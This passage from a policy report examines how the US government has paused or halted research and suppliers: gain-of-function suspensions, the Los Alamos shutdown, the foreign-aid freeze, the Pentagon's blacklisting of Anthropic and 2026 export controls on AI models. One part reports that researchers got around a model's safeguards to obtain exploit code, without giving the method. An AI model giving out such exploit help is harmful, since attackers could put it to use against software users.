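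### The broader suspension of 2025

President Trump ordered a second halt in May 2025, and it has been stricter. Within two days of his executive order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", including proposals for research contracts (NIH's *Implementation Update*). In June, NIH announced that it would terminate such projects in certain foreign countries, suspend the rest at least until the government adopted a new policy, and accept no requests for exceptions.

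The new definition also covered more than three viruses. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. It describes them as basic science aimed at understanding the bacterium better. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, sent the White House a list of another 172 awards for possible suspension.

The government published its policy in July 2026, when the suspensions had lasted about a year. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so some of the suspended projects may never restart. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended work had to remain paused until NIH set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and 90 days to set up an independent review body.

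Supporters of the policy argue that some research is too risky to do anywhere. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A similar disagreement would be likely over AI, where building a defense often resembles building the threat.

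After more than a decade of pauses, the policy still applies only to research with federal support. Its omission of privately funded work is the gap that would matter most for AI. A group of agencies will explore whether new regulation or legislation should cover such work.

### The safety shutdown at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico helps maintain U.S. nuclear weapons. In 2004, the University of California ran it under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department.

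On July 7 of that year, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded an undergraduate. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16, the laboratory's director stopped all work except activities designated as critical.

The director worked for the contractor, so this was not a stop-work order. He had consulted the NNSA the day before but made the decision himself. The NNSA at first questioned his authority to suspend work, but later accepted that running the laboratory prudently could include suspending work until it was safe.

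GAO's 2005 audit, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory*, also concluded that the contract authorized the halt. A similar right could be useful in AI contracts, because a developer's staff will usually notice an alarming test result before a contracting officer does.

The Energy Department did order a much narrower halt a week later. Every site that used classified disks and similar media had to stop work with them until it had counted and secured them. The sites other than Los Alamos reported a total cost of about $13.2 million, and several reported no extra cost. Most of the figures were estimates, but they suggest that an agency can save a lot of money by stopping only the work it is concerned about.

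### How Los Alamos restarted

Laboratory managers and NNSA officials quickly ranked 384 activities by risk. They put 341, including office work and unclassified computing, in the lowest category. Another 25 were moderately hazardous, and the remaining 18, such as work with nuclear materials, were the most dangerous.

Critical activities could continue under special oversight even if they were dangerous. The laboratory shipped nuclear fuel to France for a project that its officials said would otherwise have been delayed by several years and cost an extra $1 billion. It also kept training the FBI for nuclear emergencies, and one employee stayed in Greece to calibrate radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics.

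Almost all the low-risk work had resumed by mid-August, and almost all the moderately hazardous work by November. Most of the highest-risk work restarted between October 2004 and February 2005, and some activities remained under special oversight until May. A 90-day stop-work order issued on July 16 would have expired on October 14, when much of the dangerous work was still waiting for approval.

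Before restarting a hazardous activity, staff had to assess its safety themselves. A board of senior managers and NNSA officials then checked the assessment, and the most dangerous activities went through a further review. Both the laboratory's director and the NNSA's site manager had to approve the restart. The assessments found 430 problems that staff had to fix before resuming and 3,047 that they could fix afterwards.

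An AI developer could similarly rank its activities by risk. Answering customers' questions with a model that has been on the market for a year might be low risk, adapting that model for a new use moderate risk, and letting a new model design its own successor high risk. The developer could then resume most of its work within weeks while the riskiest part stayed on hold.

But the NNSA had an office at Los Alamos whose staff already knew the laboratory's work. An agency with a $2 million AI agreement would have few people who could judge a developer's activities, and might have to accept the developer's own ranking of them.

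The halt had limited success in changing how staff behaved. In the following year, the laboratory reported at least three more serious incidents in which staff had not followed procedures. In one, an employee who inhaled acid fumes went to the hospital but did not tell managers until seven weeks later. Some employees had long seen safety rules as an obstacle to their science, and a few months of reviews did not change that view.

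SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reported that the missing disks had never existed, so the director had stopped the laboratory partly because of a mistake in its records. The thousands of real problems that staff found after the shutdown began make the decision look better, but an AI developer could also halt work over a test result that turns out to be wrong.

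### What the delay did to other projects

Program managers at the laboratory said almost all their programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. The nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date. It kept the others partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyze results. An AI developer that tried to make up lost weeks the same way might cut safety testing, which would defeat the purpose of the pause.

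The halt also disrupted work elsewhere. Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part for them. A project to design a plutonium facility lost $14 million and up to 18 months. NASA had to use heaters left over from an earlier mission for its spacecraft.

The standard stop-work clause would not have covered most of these losses, because other organizations bore them. If a developer's model were part of several government systems, stopping work on it could also delay projects whose managers had no say in the order.

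### Why the cost estimates differed

Los Alamos estimated that the halt cost $121 million, while the NNSA estimated that it cost at most $370 million. For comparison, the laboratory spent about $2 billion in fiscal year 2004. The GAO concluded that neither estimate was accurate, because nobody had recorded how much time employees spent on the halt.

Los Alamos and the NNSA therefore each used a formula. Los Alamos asked managers what share of their staff's time normally went to work at each level of risk, and stopped counting each share once that work resumed. The NNSA, which could not check those shares, counted all of a unit's labor costs until every activity in the unit had resumed.

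The GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work.

| Work still stopped | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by the NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Moderate and high risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
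| High risk only | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory also left out much of the cost of administration and other support. The GAO found that including it would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. That would have closed only $34 million of the $249 million gap, so most of the gap came from the treatment of units that had partly restarted.

Even with accurate time records, it would have been hard to decide how to count the time of scientists who could not do their usual experiments. They wrote papers, planned future work and caught up on easier projects, which had some value to the laboratory but was not what they would otherwise have been doing. The same problem would arise if a developer's engineers spent a pause writing documentation or improving safety tests.

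The NNSA later asked employees to correct their time records. Los Alamos replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million, probably without producing a better figure. The laboratory did not set up separate accounting codes for the halt until January 2005, when most activities had resumed. The GAO recommended that contractors create such codes for any future halt, and the Energy Department generally agreed.

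An AI developer whose engineers and chips serve several projects at once would do well to agree on such codes before any order arrives.

### Who paid for the Los Alamos halt

The government paid for almost all of the halt. The NNSA kept funding the university throughout, under a contract that reimbursed the laboratory's reasonable and allocable costs. NNSA officials had taken part in all the key decisions about the restart, which made it harder for the agency to argue later that the work was unnecessary. The NNSA also decided that the halt had not lasted unreasonably long.

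In April 2005, the agency announced that it intended to refuse to pay $14.3 million. About $8 million was for staff during the first two days, and the rest was mainly for small claims by subcontractors and other added costs. The two sides were still negotiating in November. Even if the university lost the whole amount, the government would have covered about 88 percent of the cost by the laboratory's estimate, or 96 percent by the NNSA's.

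Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the halt but objected to taxpayers paying for the university's ineptitude (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*).

It's not clear that the promise of payment influenced the director's decision. Two weeks after the halt began, the NNSA told the laboratory that its costs would be subject to the contract's usual rules, so the director had no firm promise when he acted. But the Energy Department's laboratories had halted work for safety reasons before, and he may have expected the usual reimbursement.

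The university lost its position as the laboratory's sole manager in June 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over, GAO later reported. The Energy Department had already decided in 2003 to let others compete for the contract, so the halt was not the original reason for the change. Still, a contractor can lose future business even if it recovers nearly all the cost of a pause.

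### The foreign-aid freeze of 2025

The freeze on foreign aid was very different, because the government had no safety concern about the work. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14169, which suspended foreign aid. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main aid agency, then stopped work under contracts and grants, and terminated many of them over the following weeks.

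Contractors soon had trouble collecting money they had already earned. By March, USAID had hundreds of millions of dollars in unpaid invoices, according to Washington Technology's *Full faith and credit crisis* (2025). Nichols and Hudgins, two lawyers who represent contractors, argued in *The Government's Delays in Paying Invoices for Foreign Assistance Work* that the government had to pay on time for completed services and might also owe contractors for costs incurred under the stop-work orders.

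A bill for completed work should be the easiest to collect, since the contractor only has to show that it did what the agency ordered. An adjustment for a stop is harder to collect because the two sides must first agree on how much the stop cost. If an agency is not paying its ordinary invoices, a contractor has little reason to expect quick payment for a pause.

On February 13, a federal judge in Washington, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the freeze, which had begun 24 days earlier. He later issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant before deciding the whole case. It barred the government from enforcing the stop-work orders, suspensions and terminations from those 24 days, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. He also ordered the government to resume payments for work completed before February 13.

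In March, the Supreme Court told Judge Ali to clarify which payments the government had to make. According to PilieroMazza's *SCOTUS Greenlights Release of Foreign Aid Funds to Government Contractors*, the Court did not order immediate payment to all unpaid contractors, and it left the executive order in place.

These rulings make it doubtful that an AI developer could quickly overturn a stop-work order in court. The aid organizations had an unusually strong case because they could argue that the president was withholding money Congress had told him to spend. Even so, the freeze lasted more than three weeks before a judge intervened. A developer challenging a 90-day order might not get a decision until much of the 90 days had passed.

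### What aid contractors could still claim in 2026

It's unclear how much of the money the government had paid by 2026, but some contractors were still suing for it. In March, a Maryland business told the US Court of Federal Claims that the government owed it more than $610,000 for work on USAID projects in Zambia and Jordan (Lotshaw (2026), in *USAID Contractor Sues Feds Over $610K In Unpaid Invoices*). A frontier AI developer could wait years for a payment of that size, but a small company might go out of business first.

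People USAID had hired individually under personal services contracts brought a larger case, arguing that the agency terminated their contracts in bad faith under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. As evidence, they cite public statements such as Musk's description of USAID as a "viper's nest" of radicals. Judge David Tapp allowed the case to proceed on April 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *USAID Contractors Can Proceed With DOGE Terminations Lawsuit* (2026).

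The government had already paid some of the workers' termination costs and argued that this answered their claim, but Tapp disagreed. Crowell & Moring, the law firm that represents the workers, explains in *COFC Holds That USAID Contractors Properly Pleaded Breach of Contract* (2026) that an improper termination can entitle a contractor to damages for breach as well as the usual termination costs.

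A contractor that proves the government acted in bad faith may therefore avoid constructive termination, the doctrine that often limits contractors to an ordinary settlement. If officials used a safety concern as a pretext to punish an AI developer, their public remarks could also be evidence of bad faith. But Tapp decided only that the workers had alleged enough to continue, and they still had to prove their allegations.

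In May, the court allowed the case to proceed as a class action covering more than 1,000 USAID contract workers (Mealey's, *Class Of More Than 1,000 USAID Contract Workers Certified In Suit* (2026)). A group this large can share the cost of a lawsuit that few individuals could afford alone.

Several organizations sued the State Department and USAID in March 2026 over terminated grants and cooperative agreements, which are like grants but involve the agency more in the work. They argue that the regulations for these awards do not allow suspensions or stop-work orders on policy grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Hit With Grant Breach Lawsuit in Claims Court* (2026). Contractors would find that argument harder to make, because the stop-work clause expressly lets the government halt their work.

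Another lawsuit in Washington challenges the mass termination of both grants and contracts. The judge dismissed three claims but let 15 continue (Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*).

Ending the work has itself been expensive. USAID awarded 2TechJV a task order worth nearly $81 million to help close the agency down, and the GAO rejected a competitor's protest in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *USAID Closeout Task Order Worth $81 Million Withstands Protest* (2026)). Even if the government saves money on the aid, it still needs someone to settle the accounts after a mass termination.

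### How far these cases apply to AI

An AI pause could probably take effect quickly. Los Alamos stopped most of its work a day after its director told the NNSA of his plans, and NIH sent its first letters four days after the White House announcement. An AI developer could stop a computation even faster, if the contract covered it.

Deciding which work should continue would take longer. The virus researchers and officials spent weeks working out which experiments the pause covered, even though the government had named only three kinds of virus. Frontier AI research has no comparable list. An order to stop "dangerous capability research" could cover both training a model to write malicious code and testing whether it can.

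How long a developer could tolerate a pause depends most on competition. Los Alamos had no rival trying to take its customers while it reviewed its safety procedures. The virus pause applied to every federally funded laboratory doing the same kind of experiment, so none could use federal money to get ahead of the others. A stop-work order to a single AI developer would leave its competitors free to keep working.

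The difference in payment may have depended less on law than on whether the agency wanted the contractor to survive. The NNSA needed Los Alamos to maintain nuclear weapons and had helped plan the restart. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID and no longer needed many of its contractors. An AI developer on good terms with its agency could reasonably expect to be treated more like Los Alamos, but it would have to sign the contract without knowing whether that relationship would last.

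## Would the government stop a supplier it depends on?

In 2026, the US government cut off Anthropic, an AI supplier it depended on, after the two disagreed over who could limit the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. The military still needed more than six months to stop using them. The government was not trying to slow AI development, and Anthropic announced a new model less than six weeks after the ban.

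### The disagreement over use limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By early 2026, it was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic*. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

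In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

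Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

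### The ban and the first court orders

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

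Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its information systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one version of the designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by lawful means.

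The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other version of the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the ruling left Anthropic unable to sign new defense contracts but able to keep working for other agencies.

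Lin issued the first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, well within a 90-day stop, which is encouraging for a developer that might want to challenge a stop-work order. But the case was unusually easy to bring because the president and Hegseth had announced their motives on social media.

### How the two final rulings fit together

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, 2–1. The two courts were reviewing designations made under different statutes, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over designations under one of those statutes.

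| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Government actions under review | The § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The § 4713 designation |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Practical effect | Agencies cannot enforce the government-wide ban | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

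Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the definition applies to covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, also mentions sabotage but ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". The D.C. Circuit's majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) put it. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

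The difference in wording explains how one designation could be unlawful and the other lawful, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both applied the same Constitution to the same events. Lin saw little evidence of a real security concern. The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgment and found that it had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

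On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

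### Were there stop-work orders, and did anyone pay?

At least one agency, the NNSA, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders in early March and told its own teams to "pause work" that used the company's AI. Lin's order mentions this in a single sentence and does not identify the contracts or the clause the NNSA relied on. The NNSA's parent, the Energy Department, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic at the time, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

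These appear to be the first publicly known stop-work orders to a frontier AI developer. They were part of an attempt to end the relationship, as at USAID, and had nothing to do with the safety of Anthropic's research. Lin ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in carrying out the president's ban, and the NNSA's instructions and stop-work orders are the only department actions she describes. An agency therefore can't make retaliation lawful by carrying it out through an ordinary contract order.

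It is less clear what happened to the prototype agreement the Pentagon signed with Anthropic in 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, but the government's lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The lawyers had an interest in making the harm look small, though they were also in a better position to know than the Clearinghouse. Lin attributed the contracts' survival to her injunction.

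Neither the rulings nor the published accounts mention any payment to Anthropic for the stopped work. If the Pentagon did terminate the prototype agreement, any settlement would probably be small, because the Pentagon had obligated only about $2 million to it.

### Stopping use without stopping development

The president's ban was much broader than any stop-work order, but it prohibited using Anthropic's products, not training models. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 39 days after the ban, though Lin had suspended the ban by then.

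A stop-work order to the developer might also leave the military free to use a model it already has. Once Anthropic delivers a model for a national security system, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before installing. If a contracting officer ordered Anthropic to stop work, soldiers could keep using the old version while its replacement was delayed.

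That would make a pause in development easier for a dependent agency to accept, because its daily work could continue. But if the danger lay in the installed model, the agency would still have to switch that model off itself or tell the contractor hosting it to do so.

### What it cost the Pentagon to switch

Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the military had six months to phase out Claude because other systems already relied on it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat operations.

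By September 10, 195 days after Trump's announcement, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day deadline had passed about a week earlier, and Michael expected the Pentagon to finish by the end of the month.

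The switch took more than twice as long as a 90-day stop-work order, even though the president and the defense secretary were demanding it. An agency that suspended a service it relied on just as heavily would probably get it back before it could install a replacement. The agency would then have paid the costs of the disruption and perhaps of a half-finished migration.

The Pentagon has not published the cost of the move, much of which may have fallen on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had to redesign products they sold to the military. An equitable adjustment for Anthropic would include none of these costs. An agency deciding whether to order a pause would have to consider a total cost much larger than the amount the developer claims.

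Civilian agencies had less to undo, but some had made Claude widely available. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that staff could use it across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

### Would dependence stop an agency from ordering a pause?

Dependence on a supplier would probably make officials reluctant to interrupt its service. The contracting officer who can issue a stop-work order works for the agency that bought the system, so the order would disrupt the work of the officer's own colleagues, who might include analysts in the middle of an operation. The officer also needs approval from a more senior official, who would hear those colleagues' complaints.

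The D.C. Circuit's majority took the same risk seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. He was worried about restrictions imposed by the developer, but losing a system in the middle of an operation is just as dangerous for a soldier if a contracting officer ordered the shutdown.

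A dependent government may even try to force a supplier to keep working. Hegseth tried to do this by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. Trump banned Anthropic and, in the same message, threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Both men wanted to punish Anthropic but were unwilling to lose Claude immediately.

The government was interested in Mythos even during a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which also suggests that officials might hesitate to delay a new model from a developer they liked. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it while the government was still defending in court its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

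Still, the dispute is evidence that the government might stop a supplier it needs. It accepted months of disruption because its leaders cared a great deal about controlling how the military used AI. They might accept similar disruption over a safety problem if they cared as much about it, but nothing in the dispute suggests they did.

### What several suppliers would change

Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it. The Pentagon now uses models from several developers, and he said that users of Maven, a military data system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had an incentive to present the switch as a success, but Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, also expected little trouble from the ban because it did not depend on a single model supplier for any of its work.

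Having several suppliers makes pausing one of them less disruptive. An agency could move urgent tasks to another model for 90 days if it had already tested that model and connected it to the same data. A contract with a second company would not be enough if moving the work still took six months.

The spare suppliers would help much less if the danger were common to all frontier models. If officials were worried about automated AI research at every leading company, they would have to pause all the suppliers and would have no substitute for new work.

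### Could a pause become a punishment?

A government might use a right to pause work to punish a company whose opinions it dislikes. If a developer criticized a military program in a newspaper, an official could order it to stop work the next morning, citing "safety concerns". The company might receive its standby costs, but it would look unsafe to its other customers. An official could also threaten a pause to get a lower price.

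The damage can spread to a supplier's other customers and partners. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its sales grew quickly, but Lin gave that little weight because the growth came after her injunction had suspended most of the measures.

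Under her reasoning, a company that claims retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government must then prove that it *would* have acted anyway, not just that it could have. Anthropic had strong evidence, including Hegseth's complaint about its "master class in arrogance". Most officials who wanted to punish a critic would be more careful about what they wrote.

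A stop-work order would be easier to defend than the ban. When the government acts as an employer or a buyer, courts apply a more lenient standard that weighs the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin held that this standard did not apply to measures that reached so far beyond the government's own contracts, though she thought Anthropic would have won under it too. An order to stop one project for 90 days is an ordinary use of contractual power, so a court would probably apply the lenient standard. An agency with a worrying test result would have a good chance of meeting it.

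Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before imposing the measures. She accepted that real urgency can justify acting first. She based this finding on the combination of public disgrace and exclusion from future government work, so it may not apply to a quiet, temporary order. An agency that announced the order in a press release calling the company dangerous would be in a weaker position.

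### Signs of pretext

Lin found several signs that the Pentagon's stated reason was a pretext, meaning that it concealed the real one. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." The government's reasons also changed. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but dropped this argument after Anthropic explained that it had no access to the installed models.

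Michael was assessing Anthropic's risk while negotiating with the company, even though Pentagon rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. An AI contract could avoid a similar conflict by having one official evaluate safety and another negotiate the price, and by requiring the evaluator to record the evidence before anyone orders a stop.

Contract law also protects suppliers, because each side of a government contract owes the other a duty of good faith. An official who ordered a stop to punish a company or extract a concession would break that duty. But courts presume that federal officials act in good faith, and a contractor needs clear and convincing evidence to prove otherwise. A contractor would also usually have to obey the order and seek damages later.

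The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes these protections less certain. If its reasoning stands, the Pentagon may exclude a company under § 4713 because the company's restrictions could disrupt a system, even if the company has no hostile purpose. A developer might then agree to an unjustified pause for fear of exclusion, a much harsher measure.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and had supported the government in the Washington case. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no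 legal authority to order that.

### Which way contract terms moved in 2026

The government spent 2026 trying to remove limits on its own use of AI. The "any lawful use" instruction in Hegseth's January 9 memorandum appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". OpenAI and Oracle later accepted lawful-use terms.

None of these published terms gives the government a right to pause a developer's research, and Executive Order 14,409 did not specify who could order a halt. The government did not use procurement contracts when it intervened over OpenAI and Anthropic models in June.

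A stop-work right would not conflict with the Pentagon's position, because the government would hold it. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a "veto" over military operations, and a developer that asked for its own right to suspend a military system on safety grounds would probably meet the same objection. The Pentagon could more easily accept a clause that left the decision to its own contracting officer, though that officer would also have to explain to the system's users why it was unavailable.

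## Must the government pay if it orders a pause by law?

The government would probably owe AI developers nothing if it paused all of them for 90 days by statute or regulation. It would probably owe nothing even to a developer whose federal contract became more expensive to perform because of the pause, although a stop-work order that caused the same delay would entitle that developer to an equitable adjustment.

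### The export controls of June 2026

The best recent example of an unpaid restriction is the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyber defense.

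Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling a company that it needs an export license. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

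Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license if a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

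The department fairly regularly sends letters like this to companies that export chips to China, but they usually concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power.

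No court decided whether the letter was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A victory would have canceled the order but not compensated Legion or Anthropic for lost business.

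On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to his department's evaluation of the remaining risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

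Before the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks, in more than 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, which is a lasting drawback for customers.

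Neither side mentioned any payment to Anthropic. The company promised the government early access to new models, staff to work with its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for its research. Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of its existing cooperation. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, describes them as part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for getting the models back. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not say what would lead him to do so.

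The danger probably did not justify such a sudden order. When Anthropic tested other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

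The financial cost to Anthropic is unknown. It could still sell its older models, and 18 days is a short time. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### When does a regulation take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If officials took over a developer's data center for 90 days and used its chips for their own work, the government would have to pay. During the Second World War, the government conceded that it owed compensation for leaseholds it had condemned to support the war effort.

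By contrast, the government usually doesn't have to pay when a rule limits what owners can do with their property. An exception is a rule that permanently destroys all of a property's value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, the owner had bought two lots for $975,000 before a new statute made them worthless, and the trial court awarded him about $1.2 million. He would not have had an automatic right to payment if the lots had lost only 95 percent of their value.

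For a partial loss, courts weigh the circumstances. They use factors named after *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about whether New York City could stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it:

- how large the economic loss is;
- how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested; and
- what kind of action the government took, including whether it singled out one owner or spread the burden widely.

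The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the closest precedent for a temporary halt. Lake Tahoe was losing its clarity because runoff from new buildings and roads fed algae. A regional agency banned almost all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The agency expected to finish the plan sooner, but the ban lasted 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984.

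The landowners, including about 400 people with vacant lots, argued that the government must pay whenever it bars all economic use of land, however briefly. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It considered each property as a whole, including the years after the ban, and reasoned that a lot would regain its value once the owner could build on it. The landowners' rule would also have made the government pay for ordinary delays in issuing building permits.

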